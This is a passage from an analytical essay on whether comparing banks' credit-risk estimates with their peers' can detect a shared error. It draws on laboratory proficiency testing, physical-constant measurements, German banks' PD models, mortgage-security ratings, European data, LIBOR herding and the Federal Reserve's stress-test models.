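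The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015) describes the same weakness in ISO 13528, its standard on the statistics of these tests. When laboratories generally use a faulty method, the consensus may contain an unknown bias, and the stated uncertainty of the assigned value will not reflect it. The confidence interval for the five banks had the same defect.

Some organisers also set the acceptable error from the spread of the participants' results. About 95% of laboratories then pass in every round, however good or bad they are, and ISO notes that generally poor performance will go undetected. If the five banks were laboratories, one common formula would give a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, based on the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles. Bank 1 would score about −4.0 and Bank 5 about 4.7, so Bank 5 would get the worst score even though it is the most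 accurate if the true PD is 2.0%.

ISO gives an example from water testing. The organiser makes up a sample containing 4.0 micrograms per litre of a regulated substance. The participants' average is 3.2, and their standard deviation is 1.1. The regulations accept any result within three standard deviations of that average, so a laboratory that found none of the substance would pass. To prevent this, the scheme also fails any result below 10% of the amount the organiser put in. This limit is loose, but it doesn't depend on the participants' results, and it catches a laboratory that reports zero.

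Chemists nevertheless defend consensus values from experience. According to Thompson et al., these values are usually very close to reliable reference values, and an undetected bias across the whole population is rare except in small groups that use the same method. They add that laboratories usually correct such a bias quickly once someone recognises it. This is perhaps the best evidence for comparing peers, because chemists can check the consensus against known quantities. It shows that errors in chemistry are often independent enough for the consensus to be accurate. It applies to banks or AI developers only if their errors are as independent as those of chemists using a variety of methods.

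Where a reliable independent value exists, ISO tells organisers to compare the consensus with it and to investigate if the difference is more than twice its uncertainty. ISO lists "a common bias in the results of the participants" as one possible cause. According to the introduction to the current edition, ISO (2022), assigned values and scoring criteria that do not depend on the participants' results generally have advantages.

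Consensus values sometimes fail a check against a reference method. *Determination of 24,25-dihydroxyvitamin D3 in Vitamin D External Quality Assessment Scheme samples*, a 2023 paper, compared the participating laboratories' consensus with a reference method for 90 stored blood samples. The consensus values for this breakdown product of vitamin D were not good enough to assess the laboratories' accuracy.

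A case from Australia shows how a comparison among peers can miss an error they share. Laboratories used a test made by Roche to measure gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. In May 2016 Roche recalled the chemicals for the test because they were giving results 15–20% too high. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) examines why one laboratory had not noticed. The national quality scheme had compared its results with those of other laboratories that used the same Roche test, and all of them had the same error, so its results looked acceptable.

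Roche then brought the test back with a correction factor of 0.8. The factor was wrong and made results about 20% too low. The laboratory's results again stayed close to those of its peers. Australia's regulator recalled the test in March 2017, and physicians who reviewed patients' records reported no harm.

The Roche group's results had differed clearly from those of laboratories that used other methods. The scheme's data therefore contained a clue to the error, as peer data can when firms have a bias to different degrees. But laboratories knew that artificial test samples sometimes behave differently in different tests, and they probably attributed the gap to that. Bank supervisors face a similar judgment when they decide whether a difference between two groups of banks reflects their customers or their models.

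Thompson et al. also warn that with fewer than about 15 participants, the consensus is too uncertain even if they share no bias. METR counted only 12 AI developers with a published safety framework, so a consensus of their risk judgments would be weak for that reason alone.

### Physical constants

Physicists who measure a fundamental constant cannot buy a reference material to check their results against, and for long periods they have had little to compare them with except one another's results. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light. Eight recent results, from six investigators using four different methods, agreed well, and he combined them into a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. The accepted value is now 299,792, so the consensus was wrong by about four times its stated error. Birge later remarked that one would scarcely expect so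 many separate errors to go in the same direction and be about the same size.

Measurements of other constants have gone wrong in similar ways. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published as an article in 1986) describe six measurements, all from before 1973, of how far certain particles violate a symmetry of nature. The six results agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements since then have differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the change. Jeng reports that Henrion and Fischhoff found the same pattern over a longer period in measurements of the speed of light. Results clustered around one value for years, then jumped to a new value, often many error bars away.

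Peers sometimes share an error because they use the same faulty input. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. The error went unnoticed for 15 years. Anyone who had repeated his experiment with the same figure would have confirmed his result.

Expectations can have the same effect. An experimenter whose result looks wrong will search for mistakes, and may stop searching once the result matches the accepted value. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), by the cosmologist P. J. E. Peebles, attributes the history of speed-of-light measurements largely to peer pressure and a reluctance to present results that conflicted with what people thought they knew.

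The American physicist Samuel Barnett, whose case Jeng describes, was in much the same position as Bank 5. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, now called its g-factor. They expected a value of 1 and found 1.02, with an error of 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

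Other groups later obtained values closer to 2. In these cases, physicists found the error by measuring the quantity again, usually with better methods. A supervisor has no better instrument for measuring a borrower's PD, but can count how many borrowers default.

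## Whether bank models have shared an optimistic error

Backtesting compares the number of defaults with the banks' earlier PDs. Across many banks, individual errors mostly average out, so over a long enough period the gap between the average PD and the default rate measures the shared bias. If that gap has always been small, it matters little that peer benchmarking cannot detect shared bias.

### What backtesting can detect

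A PD describes a long-run average, so one bad year doesn't prove that a bank was optimistic. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, an EBA staff paper, work through a case in which a bank gives 200 borrowers a PD of 5%, so it expects 10 defaults a year. If borrowers defaulted independently, a bank with a correct PD would see more than 15 defaults in only about one year in 20, and a supervisor could treat a higher count as a sign of optimism. But recessions hit many borrowers together. A modest correlation between borrowers raises that threshold from 15 to 20 defaults, and a strong tendency for bad years to follow bad years raises it to 27.

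If the true PD were 10%, twice the bank's figure, the group would have about 20 defaults in an average year and would usually pass. Pooling the records of many banks helps, but banks in one region go through the same recessions, so extra years of data help more than extra banks.

### German banks after 2007

Germany's introduction of internal models gave economists an unusually good test because, for several years, the same banks had a reason to report low PDs on some loans but not on others. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied 1,603 German banks. Only 45 adopted internal models after the rules changed in 2007, but they made about half of the loans.

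The 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once. Each gave the supervisor a plan that divided its lending into portfolios, and the supervisor approved the models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. A bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it. The bank could not pick out individual loans for early treatment or move a portfolio back later.

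A lower PD reduced a bank's capital requirement only in approved portfolios. Banks also had to report PDs for portfolios awaiting approval, but the standardised approach set the capital for those. Behn and colleagues took loans from both kinds of portfolio in the Bundesbank's credit register, which covers exposures of €1.5 million or more. For each year from 2008 to 2012, they compared the reported PD with whether the borrower defaulted within the next four quarters.

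For approved loans, yearly default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%, above the average PD of 1.8% in all five years. For the waiting loans, the average PD was 2.6% and default rates ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%, so the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. In Behn and colleagues' 2015 draft, the shortfall for the approved loans is between 0.5 and 1 percentage point.

The deep recession in this period can't fully explain the shortfall. A long-run average should fall short of actual defaults during one, but this shortfall continued through the recovery, and the same banks' waiting loans didn't have it. The difference between the two groups' errors shrank from 1.6 percentage points in 2008 to 1.0 in 2012.

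The two kinds of portfolio might also have contained different kinds of firm. To rule this out, Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks, with one loan in an approved portfolio and another in a portfolio still awaiting approval. For the same firm in the same year, PDs were 22–29% lower on loans in approved portfolios. Correcting a gap of that size at the median PD would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

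This last step is a peer comparison, and only the defaults showed which group of estimates was wrong. The EBA's comparison of common counterparties lacks even this contrast, because it covers approved models, and every bank using one gains from a low PD.

The approved models ranked borrowers well, separating the firms that later defaulted from those that did not slightly better than the waiting models did. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have been satisfied, but the reported PDs were too low, and the error was largest for the firms that looked safest. The table divides the approved loans into four equal groups by reported PD and shows the capital a bank would need for each €100 of unsecured lending.

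| Reported PD | Default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital at the reported PD | Capital at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

The pattern matches the banks' incentives. The Basel formula is steepest at low PDs, so a small reduction in a PD saves the most capital when the PD is already very low. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the approved loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The group with the lowest PDs accounts for €24.4 billion of that increase. The total probably overstates the lasting shortfall, since the formula is designed for long-run average default rates and these years included a recession.

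The error differed across banks. For the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower PDs, and banks with capital ratios above 16.7% tended to overestimate PDs. In the error model, kᵢ, each bank's share of the bias, varied with how badly the bank needed to save capital. Comparing the 45 banks would therefore have shown some spread, and a supervisor could have questioned the banks with the least capital, but the average was itself too low.

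### What the interest rates imply

Banks can share an error honestly, for example when they all learn from the same few good years. Interest rates suggest that the error in Germany was not honest. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on approved loans and 7.9% on waiting ones, and the difference also held for the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its own PDs should have charged less for the approved loans, because they had lower PDs and needed less capital. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it without reporting it to the supervisor.

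The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. German banks do not report interest rates, so the economists worked them out from repayment patterns and the borrowers' accounts. They could do this for only 11,759 yearly loan observations, a small part of the sample. They also acknowledged in the 2015 draft that a bank with little competition in one type of lending could charge high rates regardless of risk. Their best reply is that the shortfall was largest where a low PD saved the most capital, which market power doesn't explain.

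Every bank's estimates could also have become too optimistic without anyone adjusting a number. A firm tends to borrow from the bank that offers the best terms, which is often the bank whose model happens to overrate it, so each bank's new lending fills up with firms that its own model has overrated. The timing of the loans fits this explanation. Approved loans made in the year after the reform had a shortfall about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 than those made in the year before it, and about 1 point larger in 2010. When an existing loan moved to an approved portfolio, its PD did not change significantly.

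That timing also fits a bank that leaves unfavourable soft information, such as doubts about a firm's managers, out of its ratings for new customers. Behn and colleagues accept that unconscious selection may have played a part, but think the interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk. They also tested whether rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting their models, in which case banks with more freedom should have done better. But the mismatch between risk weights and actual losses was worse under the advanced approach, where banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

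Supervisors missed the problem because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, with few defaults per model, and didn't see interest rates. Lowering the PDs of existing loans would have attracted attention, but the shortfall arose in the PDs of new loans.

### The mortgage securities that rating agencies agreed on

In a larger example, from before 2008, the estimates came from rating agencies rather than banks' internal models. American banks bundled home loans into bonds and cut each bond into slices, called tranches, with the safest tranche first in line for payment. The agencies graded the tranches from AAA downwards. Banks then bundled the lower-rated tranches, often graded BBB, into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and much of each CDO received a high rating.

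The second step depended on an assumption about correlation. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, the securities firms argued that pooling many BBB securities would spread the risk, and the agencies agreed. They thought that if one security went bad, another had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. But the securities all depended on the American housing market, and mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006.

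The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report, puts the mortgage-backed securities that Moody's rated between 2000 and 2007 at $4.7 trillion, and the CDOs at $736 billion. According to the Commission's conclusions, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of similar securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. A downgrade is a revised opinion, so these figures measure how far Moody's moved from its earlier judgments, not how much investors lost.

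An investor who compared two agencies' ratings was comparing opinions based on the same assumption. The comparison could still expose one agency's leniency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be among the early downgrades, perhaps because issuers had shopped around for a generous grade. But a second rating gave no protection against an error in the assumption the agencies shared.

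The agencies also had similar incentives, since the issuers paid for the ratings. An opening statement from a 2010 investigation by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reports that the revenue of the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. As with the German banks, optimism was profitable for all the agencies at the same time.

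### European estimates since 2015

More recent European data suggest that banks' estimates have been conservative rather than optimistic. In its 2025 credit report, the EBA found that banks' PDs at the end of 2024 were on average higher than their ten-year average default rates in every class of lending. After its 2019 exercise, the EBA also reported that estimates for high-default lending were generally on the conservative side.

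Casellina and colleagues studied loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 European banks from 2017 to 2024. The average PD was 1.5 times the default rate, and the ratio was at least 1.2 in every year. This is the opposite of what Behn and colleagues found and, if anything, suggests shared pessimism.

But the ratio of PD to default rate varied widely between banks around the average, from about 0.5 at the 10th percentile to about 7 at the 90th. One bank's caution doesn't protect the creditors of another, so Casellina and colleagues also counted the lending in rating grades where defaults exceeded the tolerable limit. If borrowers default independently, 16.7% of the lending is in such grades. With the correlations they consider realistic, the figure drops to about 3%. That figure assumes a high value for how strongly bad years follow one another, and the lower value suggested by their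 own data gives 3.5–5.5%.

They also tried a test that uses each grade's second-worst year, so that a single freak year can't decide the result. It flagged 16.1% of the lending, including grades with low PDs that had passed the one-year test. In simulations, however, the test rejected about 11% of correct PDs when default rates were persistent, so some of the flagged grades will be false alarms.

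Some banks failed repeatedly. At one of them, grades containing more than half of its lending to these companies failed the simple test every year from 2018 to 2024, while a fifth of the banks had no failures. Errors this uneven are individual banks' errors, which peer benchmarking can help to find. Raising the failing PDs enough to pass would only slightly lower the banks' Tier 1 ratio, which compares their best-quality capital with their RWA, from 15.7% to between 15.6% and 15.7%.

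The test failures again cluster among the safest borrowers. With correlations allowed for, 6.8% of lending in grades with PDs below 1% fails the test, compared with 0.4% in riskier grades. German banks also underestimated risk most in the range below 1%.

### How much comfort the recent figures give

The comparison with ten years of defaults depends on which years it covers, and these leave out the financial crisis and most of the euro area's debt crisis. The pandemic caused a severe recession in 2020, but the default rate in Casellina and colleagues' data fell from 1.5% in 2019 to 1.4% in 2020 and 1.1% in 2021, while governments guaranteed loans and let borrowers postpone payments. Casellina and colleagues suggest that the end of this support explains why somewhat more lending failed the test in 2023 and 2024.

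Yearly default rates in the data averaged about 1.4% and PDs about 2.1%. By a rough calculation, if two years in every ten were bad, the default rate in those years would have to reach about 4.6% for the long-run average to match the PDs. The worst year in the data was 2.0%. The PDs would therefore still be high enough after a fairly serious downturn, though perhaps not after one that lasted several years.

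Lending to households gives more reason for concern. The EBA reports that default rates have risen since 2022 for most retail lending, and that in some cases PDs have risen less than default rates. It sees this as a possible sign that PD estimates are becoming less conservative, especially in portfolios that are sensitive to the economy. Part of the lag arises because PDs based on many years of data respond slowly to rising defaults, and because banks take time to update their models. But such a lag affects many banks at once and in the same direction.

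Some of the caution in the figures may come from the rules rather than from the banks. The rules require a regulatory PD to include a margin for uncertainty, and they also set minimum values. The effect of a minimum is clearest in mortgages, where banks had to assume they would lose at least 10% of a loan after a default. Many banks estimate a smaller loss in their accounts.

Banks also estimate PDs for their financial statements, under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, without these margins and minimums. The EBA compared the two sets of PDs for the end of 2024. At the median bank, the accounting PD was 63% of the regulatory PD for home mortgages, about 80% for companies other than the largest and smallest, and 90% for credit cards and similar lending. At roughly a quarter of banks, the accounting PD was higher. Accounting PDs respond more to current economic conditions, so they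 would tend to be lower in a calm year even if regulatory PDs had no margins.

For loans to small and medium-sized companies, the two comparisons can be combined. Regulatory PDs were about 1.5 times the default rate, and the median accounting PD was 65–79% of the regulatory one, depending on the approach, so accounting PDs were between 1.0 and 1.2 times the default rate. This is only a rough guide because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that the banks' own estimates were close to recent default rates and that most of the cushion came from the rules.

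Unlike peer comparison, rules can remove shared optimism, because a margin that every bank must add raises all their risk estimates. The EBA's roadmap and the European Central Bank's review of models at the banks it supervises may explain much of the contrast with Germany in 2008–2012, but the comparison can't prove this because the two sets of data also differ in country, type of borrower and economic conditions. Behn and colleagues' figures describe models that supervisors have since made banks repair or replace.

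### Where the shared error appears

There is good evidence of shared optimism about German corporate loans under approved models between 2008 and 2012, where the error was large enough to matter for capital, and about American mortgage securities rated in the years before 2007. Behn and colleagues list three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings. For European banks as a group over the decade to 2024, the data show no optimism in the average regulatory PD, though some retail estimates are moving toward it. The data also can't show how the same PDs would perform in a crisis like that of 2008.

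None of this was visible in the spread of the estimates. The German error became clear from five years of default records and a group of loans on which the banks had nothing to gain from a low PD. The agencies' error became clear when American homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. It also took a decade of defaults to show that recent European estimates were cautious. A fall in RWA density may appear sooner, but it isn't clear evidence of growing optimism, because density also falls when banks lend to safer customers.

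## Whether comparison moves banks toward the middle of the group

The German banks and the rating agencies made a shared error even though no supervisor was comparing their estimates. Critics of peer benchmarking argue that comparison can make such an error worse. A bank that expects questions whenever its estimates stand out has a reason to report figures closer to those of other banks, whatever its own records suggest. Article 78 addresses this risk by forbidding corrections that cause herd behaviour.

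### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

John Maynard Keynes described the motive for staying close to the group in a 1931 essay. A "sound" banker, he wrote, is not one who foresees danger and avoids it, but one who, when he is ruined, is ruined in the conventional way along with his fellows, so that nobody can really blame him. A banker who stays cautious in a boom loses customers every year and has nothing to show for it until the crash, while one who joins in loses money when everyone else does.

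In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest in similar projects. Smart managers receive a useful signal about whether the project will pay, and the rest receive noise. Nobody knows who is smart, including the managers, so employers judge them by whether they were right and whether they agreed with each other. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal because they are observing the same thing, while noise differs from person to person. A manager who is wrong alone therefore probably received noise, while two who make the same mistake may both be smart but unlucky.

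Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that good and bad projects are equally common, and that noise is right half the time. Smart managers all receive the same signal, and it is right 80% of the time. If employers assume that each manager acts on his own signal, Bayes' rule gives these verdicts on the second manager:

| Second manager's decision | Chance that he is smart |
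|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first manager's | 65% |
| Right, but different | 53% |
| Wrong, but the same | 46% |
| Wrong, and different | 13% |

Suppose the first manager invests, but the second manager's signal is unfavorable. The two signals are equally reliable, so the project has a 50% chance of being good. If the second manager follows his own signal, his expected reputation is the average of 53% and 13%, or 33%. If he copies the first manager, it is the average of 65% and 46%, or about 55%, so he copies. Employers soon work out that he would have copied whatever his signal was, so they learn nothing from his agreement and his reputation stays at 50%. That is still better than 33%, so he still copies, and the information in his signal is lost.

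The result depends on smart managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a manager who was wrong alone would look no worse than one who was wrong along with others, and the second manager would gain nothing by copying the first. Banks fit this assumption fairly well because they lend in the same economy under the same rules.

The model fits banks less well in other ways. Its managers choose once, whereas a supervisor sees a bank's defaults every year and can eventually recognise that a lone pessimist was right. That may take only a few years for credit cards. But a bank can easily go five years without a default on its loans to large companies, so the supervisor may never get the evidence, and the pull toward the group should be strongest for those loans.

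A bank that moves toward its peers isn't necessarily herding. If four competent lenders put a company's probability of default near 1.2% and a fifth puts it at 1.9%, the fifth has learned something and should probably lower its estimate a little. It is herding only if it moves to avoid questions about why its estimate differs, and the two cases look much the same from outside.

### The five banks after a round of questions

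The five banks in the earlier example reported PDs of 0.6%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% and 1.9% for one company. Suppose the supervisor challenges Bank 1, and it raises its estimate to 1.1%. No supervisor asks Bank 5 to change its estimate, because Article 78 gives grounds for correcting only estimates that are too low. But on a €100 million loan, Bank 5 needs about €9.1 million of capital at 1.9%, and would need about €8.1 million at Bank 4's 1.3%. Once Bank 5 learns from the exercise that it is the most pessimistic lender, its finance director has a good argument for lowering the estimate to 1.3%.

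| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PDs | 0.6, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.9% | 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Group's average | 1.22% | 1.20% |
| Banks' average squared error if the true PD is 1.2% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Banks' average squared error if the true PD is 2.0% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Error of the group's average if the true PD is 2.0% | 0.78 points | 0.80 points |
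| Capital for all five loans | €38.7 million | €39.3 million |

If the true PD is 1.2%, the round of questions removed nearly all the error. If it is 2.0%, the banks' average error fell slightly, but only because Bank 1's estimate was so far off at the start. The group's average estimate moved slightly further from the true PD, and Bank 5, which was almost right before, is now off by 0.7 percentage points.

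Defenders of benchmarking can fairly point to the last row, because herding doesn't weaken the five banks taken together in this example. Correcting Bank 1 adds about €1.6 million of capital, while Bank 5's cut removes only about €1 million. The fall in the banks' average PD is trivial.

The supervisor loses evidence when the estimates converge. Before the round, someone who came across a default rate of 2% for similar companies could have asked what Bank 5 knew that the others didn't. Afterwards no bank stands out. Next year's median will also come from estimates that banks have already adjusted in response to this year's, so the five reports will contain fewer independent opinions.

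The EBA's usual measure of dispersion would not show the change. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 1.1% and 1.3% both before and after, because each outlying bank moved only as far as its neighbour's figure.

Bank 5 can't always cut its PD so easily, because a material change to a model needs the supervisor's authorisation, and the supervisor may ask for better evidence than a list of other banks' estimates. It therefore matters how often supervisors refuse, which the EBA's reports do not establish.

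### What has happened to European estimates

The EBA tracked 40 banks' average PDs for lending to companies from the end of 2015 to the middle of 2025. The band from the 5th to the 95th percentile narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5, while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles hardly changed. As in the five-bank example, the banks at the edges moved inward and the middle half stayed where it was.

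Other causes could produce the same narrowing. The EBA suggests that it may come from efforts by regulators and supervisors to make banks' methods more alike. Its own roadmap and the European Central Bank's review of models both fall within these years. If one bank used to count borrowers as defaulted much later than its competitors did, a common definition would bring its PD closer to theirs even if no bank copied another.

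Banks' customers may also have become more alike. The EBA's figure for each bank is an average over all its corporate lending, so it falls when a bank drops its riskiest clients. The EBA excluded banks whose total assets or average PD jumped abnormally from one quarter to the next, which deals with mergers but not with gradual changes in a bank's lending.

Other EBA data bear more directly on herding. The yearly exercise also compares banks' estimates of how much they lose when a borrower defaults, and those estimates show no clear narrowing. If comparison alone drew banks together, these estimates should have narrowed too. But losses after default depend heavily on collateral and national insolvency law, so a bank that stands out can plausibly explain the difference and would feel less pressure to move toward the group.

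The EBA also sorted banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. If every bank relied on its own record, PDs should differ clearly between the groups. Average PDs do rise with the default rate, but the groups overlap a great deal, and for corporate lending the two groups with the lowest default rates are hard to tell apart. Herding would produce this kind of overlap, with similar PDs at banks with different records. But PDs also vary widely within each group, so banks with similar records often disagree, which is hard to reconcile with strong herding.

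In eight of nine classes of lending, the PDs in banks' accounts vary more from bank to bank than their regulatory PDs do. For mid-sized corporate borrowers under the advanced approach, the standard deviation is 74% of the average for accounting PDs and 40% for regulatory ones. Supervisors' yearly comparison covered only the regulatory PDs until the 2024 amendment.

The margins and minimum values in regulatory PDs may account for much of the difference. But the amendment allows a useful test. If accounting PDs begin to converge now that supervisors compare them too, while the accounting rules stay the same, harmonised rules will be a poor explanation for the convergence. Another test would be whether PDs converge faster for companies on the EBA's common list than for similar companies that are not on it.

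### A longer decline in reported risk

Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2024) used a wider and longer dataset in *Back to the roots of internal credit risk models*, covering 52 listed banks from 14 European countries between 2007 and 2019. They looked at RWA density (risk-weighted assets divided by total assets), which measures how risky a bank says its assets are on average. They expected densities to spread apart once banks adopted internal models, because the models are supposed to pick up differences that the fixed table ignores.

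The average density fell from 49.8% to 35.5%, and the standard deviation fell from 18.7 to 13.2 percentage points. Densities at banks that kept the fixed table stayed about the same.

The standard deviation fell, but the average fell at about the same rate. The standard deviation was 38% of the average in 2007 and 37% in 2019, so the banks were about as far apart in relative terms. If every bank had cut its density by 29%, the figures would be nearly the same. This is the proportional bias from the earlier example, where halving every PD made the banks appear to agree more.

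The lowest densities stayed roughly level while the highest dropped sharply, which is why Böhnke and colleagues describe a downward convergence. The average density at Italian banks was 56.1% when they adopted internal models and 34.2% ten years later, slightly below the 35.1% at German banks. Yet over the whole period, insuring Italian government debt cost about seven times as much as insuring German debt. The samples for each country are small, but it is hard to believe that lending in Italy had become safer than lending in Germany.

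Swiss banks moved in the opposite direction, from 17.5% to 30.5%, after the Swiss authorities raised capital requirements for the two largest. This direct rule caused the increase, and Switzerland was outside the EU's benchmarking exercise.

Böhnke and colleagues tested whether bank size, loan losses, country risk or the date of adopting internal models could explain the convergence, and concluded that these factors did not fully explain it. Densities fell further in Sweden and Denmark, which they class as less strictly regulated, and held steady or rose in Switzerland and Austria, where supervisors have more power. In Ireland, Italy and Spain, densities at first reflected the high country risk, then gradually fell. Böhnke and colleagues read this pattern as regulatory arbitrage, in which banks cut their required capital without cutting risk by as much. They suspect that some authorities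 held back because stricter requirements might have endangered their banks. Their account extends what Behn and colleagues found for Germany.

Their evidence is weaker against the possibility that banks' portfolios became more similar. They controlled for growth in lending and for the share of loans that went to companies, and neither explained the convergence. But they had the company share for only 37 of the 52 banks, and two banks with the same share may lend to very different companies. Their main model of quarterly changes explains about 11% of the variation, so there could be several causes.

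Peer benchmarking can't have started the decline in density. Most of the banks adopted internal models before 2009, and the average density fell from 46.1% to 40.3% in the five years after adoption, before the EU had run its first benchmarking exercise. If comparison pulled banks toward the middle, it should have raised the lowest densities as well as lowered the highest, but the lowest barely moved. The evidence suggests that banks lowered their densities to reduce capital costs, and that supervisors in some countries resisted, more than it suggests that banks moved toward the median. For PDs since 2015, herding may have contributed, but no one has separated its effect from that of the new rules.

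### What Barclays did with its LIBOR reports

There is much firmer evidence, from a different market, that a bank will change an estimate to avoid standing out. LIBOR was a reference interest rate for contracts around the world, from company loans to American mortgages. Each morning a panel of large banks, sixteen for the dollar rate during the financial crisis, reported the rate at which each thought it could borrow from other banks. The organisers discarded the four highest and four lowest reports, averaged the middle eight, and published every bank's report under its name.

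When money markets seized up in the summer of 2007, Barclays reported higher borrowing rates than most of the panel. Journalists asked whether it was having trouble raising money. Barclays believed the other banks were reporting lower rates than they could get, and that its own were closer to the truth.

In June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission announced that senior managers at Barclays had worried about press coverage, and that the people who prepared the bank's reports were told to lower them so that it would not stand out. This went on from September 2007 until May 2009. The regulators also found that Barclays' traders had for years asked for higher or lower reports to suit their own positions, which was manipulation unrelated to herding. Barclays paid about £290 million in penalties to British and American authorities.

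In the example, Barclays was in the position of Bank 5. It thought its high figure was accurate, but it moved toward the others because being the outlier was harmful to it. The trimmed average offered no protection, because the rule that stops a single bank from dragging the rate up or down by discarding extreme reports also discards an accurate report if only one bank submits it.

The LIBOR case is only partly comparable to supervisory benchmarking. LIBOR reports were public and daily, and traders took a high one as a sign that the bank was in distress. A high PD is a judgment about the borrower, and the EBA reports back to banks and their supervisors without publishing a league table. Journalists and investors, rather than a supervisor, put the pressure on Barclays. The case shows what banks will do when standing out harms them enough, and European supervisors have kept that harm much smaller.

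### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

American supervisors use a check that is, at least in principle, less exposed to this problem. Each year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, runs every large bank's data through its own models, and projects how far each bank's capital would fall over nine quarters. Since 2020 the result has determined each bank's stress capital buffer, which is part of its capital requirement. The Fed's models do not rely on the median of the banks' own estimates, so their projections can differ from those of all the banks at once.

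That independence lasts only while banks make their own judgments. According to the Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which banks would copy the Fed's method instead of building models suited to their own risks. The Fed therefore kept the details of its models secret and required banks to run their own tests as well. In 2011, William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, had compared a supervisor who tells banks exactly how to run the test to a parent who solves every homework problem and never learns whether the child could have done it alone.

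There is some evidence that stress tests make banks more alike. Böhnke and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bräuning and Fillat, which found that large American banks' portfolios became more similar in response to the tests. The Fed has also been requiring less independent testing from banks. Under the original rules, every bank with more than $10 billion of assets had to run its own test. Since the 2019 reforms, only the eight largest have had to run one every year, and most banks don't have to run one at all.

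The dispute over secrecy reached court in December 2024, when banking associations sued the Fed. They argued that models that set binding capital requirements are in effect law, and that the public must be able to comment on them. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to invite comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, and it released the full documentation at once. The vote was 6 to 1, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting.

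Barr (2025) discussed the monoculture warning in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expected banks to spend less on their own risk management and more on managing to the Fed's test, which would erode their ability to spot risks independently. He also expected them to accumulate the assets that the published models treat leniently. An error in the Fed's model would then both misstate the risk of loans that banks already held and lead many banks to make the same kind of loan.

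Barr also described how optimism could enter the model. Banks that comment on it will object to the parts that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that understate their risk. Over the years, this would remove the errors that cost banks money and leave the others, so the model would become biased toward understating risk for every bank in the test.

The banks' own comments give this some support. In a joint letter with other trade associations, the Bank Policy Institute (2026) asked the Fed to recognise guarantees and hedges more fully and to stop counting some losses twice, changes that would tend to lower projected losses. It also asked for finer categories of loans, which could raise or lower them, and for the Fed's models to follow the ordinary capital rules more closely. That would make the models and the rules more consistent, but models that borrow the rules' assumptions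 will tend to miss the same things.

Barr calculated that the changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed also proposed a new model of banks' revenue, which would have lowered them. According to a law firm's memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the Fed estimated that the proposed changes together would raise projected ratios by 0.29 points and reduce required capital by about 2.2%. Barr doubted that the revenue model would keep offsetting the other changes, because it relies on the industry's own estimates and so rewards banks for optimistic ones. If he is right, shared optimism among the banks could enter the model that is supposed to check them.

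The supporters gave better reasons than wanting lower requirements. One governor who backed the proposals argued in a statement that openness would give people confidence in the fairness of the test and let outsiders help improve the models (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, expects openness to strengthen market discipline as well (Hintze, 2026). The associations' letter relies mainly on administrative law and due process, but it also quotes the Supreme Court's observation that public comment gives an agency a chance to avoid errors.

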